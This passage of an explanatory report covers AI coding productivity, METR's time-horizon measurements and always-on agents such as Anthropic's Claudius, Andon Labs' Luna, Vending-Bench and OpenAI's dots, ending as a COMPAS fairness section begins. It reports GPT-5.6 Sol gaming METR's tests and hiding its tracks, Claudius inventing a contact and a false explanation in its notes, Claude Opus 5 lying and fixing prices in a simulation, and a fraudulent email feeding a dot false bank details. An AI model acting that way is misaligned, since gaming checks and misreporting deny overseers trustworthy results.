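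The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many developers reviewed them, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from 19% to 84%. People also reviewed less closely, and the share of pull requests on which a reviewer left a written comment fell from 39% to 21%.

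These figures imply that close human review hardly grew per reviewer. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end. The number that received a written comment from a person rose from about 39 to 65, while the number without one rose from about 61 to 245. He and colleagues also found directly that the typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout.

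The faster pace didn't obviously reduce quality, as the share of pull requests that developers later reversed stayed flat. But many faults never lead to a reversal, and the reversal rate doesn't measure whether the code became harder to maintain. The company was also unusually well suited to AI tools, so gains at most firms are likely to be smaller.

A much larger study also found a gap between writing software and releasing it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They compared how often developers who took up AI tools saved changes to their code with how often similar developers without the tools did. Tools that complete a line as the developer types increased saved changes by 40%. Agents that work alongside the developer brought the cumulative gain to 140%, and agents that work on their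 own brought it to 180%. According to MIT Sloan, the same developers started only 50% more projects and made only 30% more releases. Quartz (2026) gives 20% for releases, so the exact figure is uncertain, but both are far below the 180% gain in saved changes.

The researchers attribute the gap to steps that still depend on people. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A simple version of the standard economic formula shows how strong this limit is. Suppose AI work and human work matter equally, and human work stays the same. Output is then

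(0.5 × A⁻³ + 0.5)^(−1/3)

where A is the amount of AI work relative to its starting level, and the power of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. Multiplying AI work by 2.8, the equivalent of a 180% increase, raises output by 24%. An unlimited amount would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption for the example and don't come from the paper, but the result is close to the observed rise in releases.

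Amdahl's law and this formula both treat human work as fixed, but firms can change it. The company that He and colleagues studied let AI tools approve some code without a person. Sumner also relied mainly on agents to review other agents' work, but he backed them with 1.4 million automatic checks. Firms that rely on AI review without such checks may release more software but risk finding its faults later.

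People don't necessarily use more software when more is released. Demirer and colleagues also examined four large app marketplaces and found that the number of new apps had risen moderately, but total app use had not increased.

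## METR's measurements of how long a task AI can finish

The agents that translated Bun and wrote a C compiler finished projects that would take people months, but each session handled only a small part of the work. METR instead measures how hard a single task one agent can finish alone. Forecasters rely heavily on its results. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, called METR's test the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

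### How METR arrives at a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

1. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents.
2. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. If two people need 2 and 8 hours, the length is √(2 × 8), or 4 hours.
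3. An agent attempts every task six times, within a limit on tokens and time. In the original study it was around eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Software scores the results, and people review any runs that look like cheating.
4. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones.

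The curve can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a skilled person needs, P(t) is the model's chance of success and β sets how steeply that chance falls. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the curve passes through 80%.

Suppose a model has an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours and a 50% horizon of 16 hours, which is close to the results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Then β is about 0.84, and the model's chance of finishing an 8-hour task is 1/(1 + (8/16)^0.84), or about 64%. The author and investor Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 4 hours, which would raise that chance only to 67%.

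### Human time and running time

A 16-hour horizon means that an agent has an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, not that it can run for 16 hours. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go.

An agent can also run for a long time without having a long horizon. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people or many copies of a model could divide them up. A typical long task is repairing a complicated system in which each fix exposes a new fault.

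The human times come from people new to the task, so METR compares its 2-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in 2 hours. An employee who already knows the project might need much less time.

Even at an AI's 50% horizon, its chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

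### From minutes to a working week

The table gives METR's series. The first five results come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which introduced a larger set of 228 tasks. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | METR's interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
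| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

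The last figure is a lower bound, and METR calls any measurement above 16 hours on these tasks unreliable. The January figures are also slightly too high because of a curve-fitting mistake. METR corrected it in March, which cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

On 20 November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information in reporting that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The increase from 16 hours for Mythos Preview to 40 hours for Astra is 1.3 doublings in about five months, which fits a steady trend. But the two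 results come from different tasks, and most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

### Four doubling times

METR's publications support several estimates of how fast the horizon is growing. The last column of the table shows what each would mean for a model that starts at 16 hours.

| Data | Doubling time | Growth in a year | 16 hours, one year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 58 hours |
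| Models since 2023, 228 tasks | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 111 hours |
| Models since 2024, 228 tasks | 89 days | 17-fold | 278 hours |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10-fold | 161 hours |

The seven-month figure from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* is the 196 days in the first row. METR didn't retest the models from before 2023 on the new tasks, so that row combines old and new measurements. The next two rows are based on only 14 retested models.

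The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks, not only on the starting date. Since 2023 it was 165 days on the old set of 170 tasks, compared with 131 days on the new set. The new tasks lowered GPT-4's estimated horizon by between 35% and 57%, depending on the version, and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the measured growth between them faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

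The time a task takes a human may also be an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly changes across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, then climbs for longer ones. Progress from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

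This weakens the case for the fastest trends, because models crossed the easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025, but it doesn't remove the speed-up. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already passed 30 minutes, and the horizon grew from 1 hour with that model to 5 h 20 min with Opus 4.5 nine months later. That is a doubling about every 113 days, though the figure is rough because the intervals at both ends are wide.

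### Why the measurement stopped working

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called its enlarged set of tasks "nearly saturated", meaning the best models could do nearly all of them. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person 8 hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. Only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer.

With so few long tasks, one result can move the horizon a long way. If the position of the curve in the earlier example depended only on five 16-hour tasks, a model that passed three of them would have a 50% horizon of 26 hours, and a model that passed four would have one of 83 hours. METR's real fit uses every task, which reduces the effect of a single result but doesn't remove it. The mistake that METR corrected in March concerned regularisation, a statistical technique that keeps a fitted curve from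 taking an extreme shape. The mistake affected recent models more than early ones because there was less evidence to constrain the curve at the top of the scale.

Cheating then made the problem much worse. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that when METR tested the model, it exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to cover its tracks. Its horizon ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating. That 24-fold difference equals more than a year of progress, even at the fastest doubling time in the table. METR considered none of the figures reliable measures of the model's abilities, though it believed Sol was not far above the other leading models.

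Longer tasks are one remedy, but timing people on them is expensive. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes another measure METR has tried, the expenditure horizon, which has no upper limit. It is the budget at which an AI system and a person achieve the same improvement. METR tested it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models could spend up to $10,000 per run, and their horizons were between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 achieved an improvement of about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. The models started from a program that contestants had already sped up many times, so further gains were hard to find, and the human cost is very uncertain.

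### Is a 50% chance of success good enough?

Few employers would let someone who fails half the time work unsupervised, so the 80% horizon matters as well as the 50% one, and the two can differ widely. On the older set of tasks, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 h 49 min but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. GPT-5, released three months earlier, had reached 2 h 17 min and 25 minutes. The 50% horizon more than doubled between the two models, while the 80% horizon rose by only two minutes.

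METR replies that the two horizons follow very similar trends over time. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 3 to 4 hours supports this, since it is at least seven times that of Opus 4.5. The stall in late 2025 was therefore either brief or partly noise.

Ord's comparison of curves has already shown how uncertain the figures for 99% success are. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Even a small change to the example curve, raising its 80% horizon from 3.1 hours to 4 hours, raises its 99% horizon from about 4 minutes to about 10 minutes.

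### Are the tasks too much like programming?

METR chose tasks that software can grade, mainly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. Developers can train models intensively on such tasks because a program can check millions of attempts. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are hard to check.

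METR tested this objection in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which covers fields such as self-driving and computer use. Time horizons followed similar exponential trends across fields but at very different levels, although much of the data was less robust. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so an AI system with a 16-hour horizon in software could have a horizon of a few minutes in other work.

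The November update added tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who graded them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, since Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on test design, while models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. But there are only a few such tasks, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

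### How much messy work can models do?

METR accepts that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs, and that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some idea of the size of the gap, as it estimates how often agents complete research tasks that the company's employees give them. Between March and October 2026, success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code to run finished models.

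The type of curve METR uses can turn these figures into rough horizons if each result is placed at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. With just two points for each curve, the 80% figures are extrapolations, but they suggest that OpenAI's agents became capable of harder work much faster than they became reliable on easy work.

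Naam reaches a similar figure after allowing for researchers who set unclear or impossible tasks. He estimates an 80% horizon of 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times longer than his figure for OpenAI and 41 times longer than his figure for Google, and he argues that the gap is growing.

Part of the gap arises because METR times newcomers, while a company probably estimates how long its own experts would need. Naam notes that experts might be as much as ten times faster. If the difference were that large, OpenAI's 50% horizon would correspond to about 22 hours on METR's scale, within a factor of two of Astra's working week. At 80% success, a three- to fourfold gap would remain. METR's results are therefore better evidence of the direction of progress than of how much of an employee's work a model can take over.

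Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, judges the finished work, which avoids the question of timing. She tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, the research group where she works. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its general index of AI ability.

### Which forecasts events have overtaken

AI time horizons have grown faster than METR's original trend of doubling every seven months. METR's first paper estimated o3's horizon at about 110 minutes, and at that rate horizons would have reached about 10 hours by September 2026. Mythos Preview had already passed 10 hours in the spring.

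Some forecasts of faster progress were too early. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that there had been reasonable arguments for an 8-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 was well below that, and METR's measurements passed 8 hours about six months later, with Opus 4.6.

In a forum thread by tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, a reader pointed out that the steepest line in *AI 2027* reached an 80% horizon of 4 hours at the end of 2025. The reader doubted that any model that year would reach eight times GPT-5's 25 minutes, and none did. Mythos Preview came close to 4 hours within months, but the line was rising faster than the models' horizons. According to Naam, by November 2026 it had reached tasks that take months, whereas METR had measured a horizon of a working week at only 50% success. The AI Futures Project has since revised its forecasts.

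*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by reward) took up a sizable share of computing budgets. Growth has not slowed so far, since a doubling every 3.6 months is still a tenfold increase each year.

Anthropic said in June 2026 that AI might handle tasks that take a person weeks in 2027, if the trend held. Reaching that level on METR's tasks would now take little acceleration. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026, even the slowest doubling time in the table gives two working weeks by March 2027 and four by the end of September 2027. A horizon of weeks is much further off for the messy work that OpenAI measures.

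In spring 2026, experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century. METR's results can't overturn that forecast, because the institute defines AGI as outperforming top professionals in nearly every mainly non-physical occupation. But the institute says recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

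All these projections would change if AI sped up its own development. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR studied Anthropic's research for 11 weeks and found that the company's index of model ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and he adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals.

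## Agents that run around the clock: Anthropic's shop and OpenAI's dots

METR's tests end when the agent hands in its work, but an agent running a shop always has another delivery, customer or bill to handle. Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by giving them businesses to run, have put agents in charge of real shops since 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI began offering an always-on agent to subscribers on its more expensive plans. The shops have run for longer and outsiders have watched them more closely, so they provide better evidence of how such agents fail.

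### How an always-on agent works

An always-on agent does nothing for most of the day. One that looks after a landlord's email might work like this:

1. A schedule or an event wakes it, such as 8 a.m. or a tenant's message about a leak.
2. The harness opens a new session and loads the agent's instructions, the tenant's message and any relevant notes into the context window.
3. The agent uses its tools. It finds the landlord's usual plumber in the notes and emails him.
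4. It writes down what it did and sets a reminder to check on Thursday that the plumber came.
5. The session ends, and the model does no more work for this landlord until something wakes it again.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe both kinds of trigger. A user can set a recurring schedule or have ChatGPT prepare a summary whenever new information arrives in a chat channel. Neowin's *OpenAI launches autonomous Workspace Agents in ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI's earlier workspace agents, which teams build and share, also start on a schedule or in response to a message in the workplace chat service Slack.

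Running around the clock this way is different from having one unbroken train of thought. A night watchman who smells smoke at two o'clock is still uneasy at three, but an agent carries over only what it wrote down, and only if the harness finds the note and loads it. This gives it all the weaknesses of external memory. A false note also affects the next session just as a true one would.

An agent that works for two minutes every half hour runs for 96 minutes a day, and its owner pays only for that time. The owner can also switch to a better model, which can work from the old one's notes. Running continuously therefore depends mostly on the harness and is not evidence of a long time horizon.

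### Claude's first month as a shopkeeper

For about a month in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack. Almost all the customers were Anthropic employees. Staff from Andon Labs restocked the shop for an hourly fee and posed as the wholesaler without telling the agent. Claudius had to keep notes on its balance and expected cash flow because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window.

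Claudius did some of the job well. It quickly found suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk, began taking pre-orders when a customer suggested it, and refused requests for harmful substances. But the shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that had the same drink for free. For a time it asked customers to pay into an account it had made up.

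The largest single loss began when an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others then asked for cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, bought a lot of them and sold them for less than it had paid.

Claudius also gave employees a 25% discount. When one of them pointed out that 99% of its customers were employees, it agreed and announced that it would end discount codes. Within days it was offering them again. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too quick to grant requests.

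The oddest episode began on 31 March, when Claudius reported discussing restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, where no such person worked. When an Andon Labs employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Staff objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to email Anthropic's security team several times, although its email tool couldn't send real emails.

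Claudius returned to normal after noticing that the date was 1 April. Its notes now described a meeting with the security team where it learned that someone had altered it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. No such meeting took place. Anthropic doesn't know what started the episode or how Claudius recovered. The invented explanation happened to help, but an agent that relies on its notes could just as easily keep relying on a harmful one for months.

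### Better tools and a chief executive

The shop had largely stopped having loss-making weeks by December 2025, when Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) described a second phase. Anthropic had moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and added machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, use a web browser, keep customer records, set itself reminders and collect payment before ordering.

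Anthropic credits much of the improvement to a rule that Claudius had to check prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product. Its quotes became higher and its delivery dates later, but both were more realistic. Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same months, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the whole sale. Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. It ran on the same model as Claudius, and Anthropic thinks it shared the same blind spots. Its arithmetic was also unreliable. In one message, it compared revenue of $2,649.20 with a target of $15,000 and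 gave the gap as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too little. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages until morning about "eternal transcendence".

Customers could still talk the agents into bad decisions. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius offered that person a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, an employee persuaded Claudius that a colleague called Mihir had been elected to the job, and Anthropic's staff had to step in.

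Anthropic also lent the system to reporters at the Wall Street Journal. They manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the machine went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

### Andon Market

On 1 April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that sells books, cards, food and candles. Luna, an agent built on Claude models, manages the shop with a budget of $100,000 and instructions to make a profit. Andon Labs runs such businesses to expose safety problems before they can cause widespread harm, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

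Luna advertised for staff, held about 20 job interviews by video call with its camera off, and hired people to work in the shop. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes attendants greeting customers and filling shelves while Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers.

Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* relays a New York Times report that Luna approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop. "I have to boss the boss," an employee told the Times. Luna also posted one employee's salary in a public Slack channel. When another asked for a small advance on her pay, it offered to send the money by Venmo, a payment app on which it had no account.

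One dismissal shows how the loop can fail. Luna wrote an attendance policy when the shop opened, then lost track of it. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that an employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna did nothing for months, until Andon Labs prompted it to search its memory for existing policies and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. It then recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). The policy had been in Luna's records, but nothing caused it to look there when the employee came in late. A conventional scheduling program could have flagged the lateness after the third late arrival.

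The problem persisted with a newer model. In July, when Luna was running on Claude Fable 5, an employee opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna logged it as "no issue".

The shop's finances are poor. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that after about five months the shop had taken in around $20,000 and spent about the same on AI alone. Rent of $7,500 a month added $37,500, bringing those two costs to nearly three times the revenue, before wages or stock. Luna also priced a book that normally sells for $25 at $48.

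Reports differ on the total loss. etailment puts the remaining budget at just over $60,000, which implies a loss of about $40,000, while Entrepreneur wrote a little earlier that Luna was "down $62,000". One of them may have mistaken the money left for the money lost. The smaller loss is hard to reconcile with the known costs unless Andon Labs pays some of them separately. Spending $40,000 of the budget and $20,000 of revenue would cover the rent and the AI bill but leave only about $2,500 for stock and five months of wages.

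Shopifreaks' *Andon Labs scales its AI-run vending machine experiment into autonomous AI-operated stores* (2026) reports that Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune in June that its shops and cafés have no human decision-makers. The dismissal doesn't fit that description, and etailment notes that the lab has also stepped in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow employment law. Petersson later told the New York Times that the experiment shows businesses shouldn't give AI full control.

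### The simulated vending machine

Real shops are slow and each one is different, so Andon Labs also built a simulation. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the original version, in which an agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine. It has to find suppliers, order by email, have the machine stocked, and set prices. The agent sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history but can save notes in three kinds of database. Its score is its cash plus the value of its stock. Each model had five runs, and one inexperienced person played for five hours.

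| Player | Average final worth | Worst run | Average day sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 | still selling at day 67 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $420 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |

The best model earned far more than the person on average, but every model had runs that went wrong, and most of these failures began with the same small mistake. The agent read an expected delivery date in a supplier's email, assumed the goods had arrived by the morning of that date, although they could come later in the day, and told its helper to stock the machine. The helper found nothing to stock. A person would have looked again in the afternoon. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a financial crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent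 a supplier increasingly extreme legal threats, ending with a deadline of one second. o3-mini began typing its commands as ordinary text, so none of them ran for about 1,300 messages.

Backlund and Petersson doubt that a full memory caused these breakdowns. Across nine models, the day the agent's 30,000-token memory filled up and the day its sales stopped were barely correlated (0.17), and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory filled. GPT-4o mini also did worse with 60,000 tokens than with 10,000. But in seven of the nine models, sales stopped after the memory had filled, so the loss of older details may still have contributed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary every day but never read one back, so its notes were little help.

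Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder successor that lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would end the year with about $63,000, and the top models reach only a small fraction of that. Models looked better on the original test partly because they were competing with one beginner.

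In the summer of 2026, Andon Labs ran a version of the simulation in which three models had rival machines on the same street and could email each other. Claude Opus 5 came first with an average of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That is about 18% of the human estimate, though the comparison is rough because the machines shared customers. Claude also lied to its rivals and suppliers and broke 11 agreements, many of them to fix prices, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). A test that scores only the final balance rewards such conduct. In the simulation, Claude behaved almost the opposite way to Luna, which indulged its staff, so a good score is a weak guide to how an agent would run a real shop.

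### What OpenAI's dots do

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI introduced dots, agents in ChatGPT that each pursue a goal between conversations. A dot runs on GPT-6 Astra and has its own cloud computer, which the user can open at any time to see what it is doing, according to *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026). It can reach more than 4,000 apps and, with permission, work on the user's laptop. Users can contact it through ChatGPT, Slack or Teams, and OpenAI began offering text messaging to some US subscribers on 28 October.

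OpenAI says a dot can work on one job while several others are under way. Digital Trends (2026) reports that dots run tasks through ChatGPT Work and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, so a dot may do this partly by handing jobs to separate sessions. That would make it more like a coordinator than a single agent that switches between jobs. OpenAI's examples don't test whether a dot can handle several jobs without mixing them up.

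When a dot has no task, it looks for ways to help, which OpenAI calls proactive research. During this research, it can read the user's connected apps but can't send messages or change anything.

The user sets which actions a dot may take alone, which need approval and which it may never take. Actions that could affect the user's accounts or share information must also pass a check called auto-review, and a monitoring system can pause or stop a dot over a safety concern. OpenAI warns that dots "can still make mistakes" and tells users to review consequential work. At launch, OpenAI limited dots to adults, excluded Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and left the feature off by default for large organisations.

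Read-only access prevents a dot from acting on its own initiative, but it doesn't keep false information out. Suppose a fraudster emails a small firm claiming that a supplier has changed its bank details. The dot could note the new account number while idle and use it a week later, when the owner asks it to prepare the supplier's payment. The owner's approval would then be the last safeguard, and the payment would look routine.

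### Early use and rivals

The evidence on how well dots work is mostly anecdotal. OpenAI says its own teams use dots to investigate bugs as soon as someone reports one in Slack and to turn designs into working apps. When an outside tester forgot to bill a publication, his dot detected the omission, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it. OpenAI chose these examples, so they don't show how often dots make mistakes.

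Heavy use of dots in October also wouldn't prove that people would pay for them, because at least some of that use wouldn't count towards subscribers' usage limits. According to OpenAI's release notes, no dot use would count for the first month, but Digital Trends reports that only conversations are free and the tasks a dot runs do count.

Meta released a rival, Muse, in the United States on 8 September. It also has a dedicated cloud computer, and Meta says most uses are free. Muse dominated the app charts before dots appeared, according to Digital Trends, but charts reflect how many people try an app, not how many keep using it. The same article lists xAI's Grok Bots and Anthropic's Claude Cowork as other moves towards always-on agents.

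### What holds these agents back

Cost is a serious limit for a small business. Luna's AI bill is about $4,000 a month, more than half the shop's rent. A ChatGPT Pro subscription with a dot can cost $200, but it has usage limits that a dot working as constantly as Luna might well exceed. Cheaper computing would help, unless agents used more of it as the price fell.

Errors also build up in a job that never ends. One bad step may make a single long task fail, but an agent running a shop carries on, and the mistake stays until somebody notices it. An agent that wakes every half hour has 1,440 sessions in a 30-day month. If one session in 1,000 contains a serious mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of a month without any is 0.999¹⁴⁴⁰, or about 24%. The owner would need some routine for finding mistakes, since a dot's list of completed work wouldn't necessarily reveal them.

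Because the agent acts on messages from other people, it is vulnerable to attacks as well as bad bargains. Claudius lost snacks and metal cubes to persuasive customers. An attacker could do more harm through a dot connected to email, calendars and company files, and anyone who can email its owner can get text to it. In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic never gave Claudius access to a payment system, so a person had to check each purchase. This is probably the most effective protection, but it takes up someone's time.

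Supervision also takes time. If an agent asks for approval 15 times a day and each request takes two minutes to check properly, its owner spends half an hour a day on approvals. Owners can save time by approving requests without looking or letting the agent do more alone, but both remove the protection. Having a second agent supervise also saves time, but Seymour Cash's approvals suggest that the supervisor should at least run on a different model with different instructions. AI companies paused some of their own work on agents in 2026 after agents acted outside their authority.

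### Altman's six months

In August 2026 Sam Altman reportedly said that a full assistant was one model generation, or six months, away. If he meant GPT-6, that generation was available within weeks, and dots run on its most powerful model. The six-month estimate runs until February 2027.

Whether Altman was right depends on what "full" means. Dots already take on a goal, keep working between conversations and bring back results for approval, so on a modest definition he was right early. A stricter test is whether someone could hand over a whole area of work, such as all their invoices, and stop checking it. OpenAI advises people to review consequential work, which implies that dots don't yet pass. Luna has run for longer than any dot, and after four months people still had to remind it of its own rules. Passing the stricter test by February would require reliability to improve rapidly, but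 in the models that Rabanser and colleagues tested, it rose much more slowly than accuracy.

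## The COMPAS risk score and the conflict between definitions of fairness

The evidence on AI's fourth expected ability, making large numbers of fair decisions, goes back further than the evidence on always-on agents. For more than twenty years, some US courts have used statistical scores to predict reoffending. In 2016, a public dispute arose over whether one of these scores, COMPAS, was racially biased. The two sides used the same records but defined fairness differently, and mathematicians soon proved that no score could satisfy both definitions except in special cases.

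### What COMPAS does

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) was made by Northpointe, which now trades as equivant. The score doesn't come from a language model. *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in courts (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), reports that the company keeps the formula secret, but that attempts to reconstruct it suggest it mostly adds up weighted factors.

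A COMPAS assessment has 137 items, which come from the defendant's answers or from criminal records. They include whether a parent went to prison, but not the defendant's race. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of the items identify needs such as drug treatment and are not used in the risk score. The score runs from 1 to 10, and equivant labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

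Broward County in Florida used the score mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Wisconsin judges saw COMPAS scores at sentencing. In one Wisconsin case, the prosecution and defence had agreed on a plea deal for a man who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, and the prosecutor recommended a year in county jail. The judge looked at the man's scores, rejected the deal and sent him to state prison for two years. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation by the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, describes the case.

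### The figures on each side

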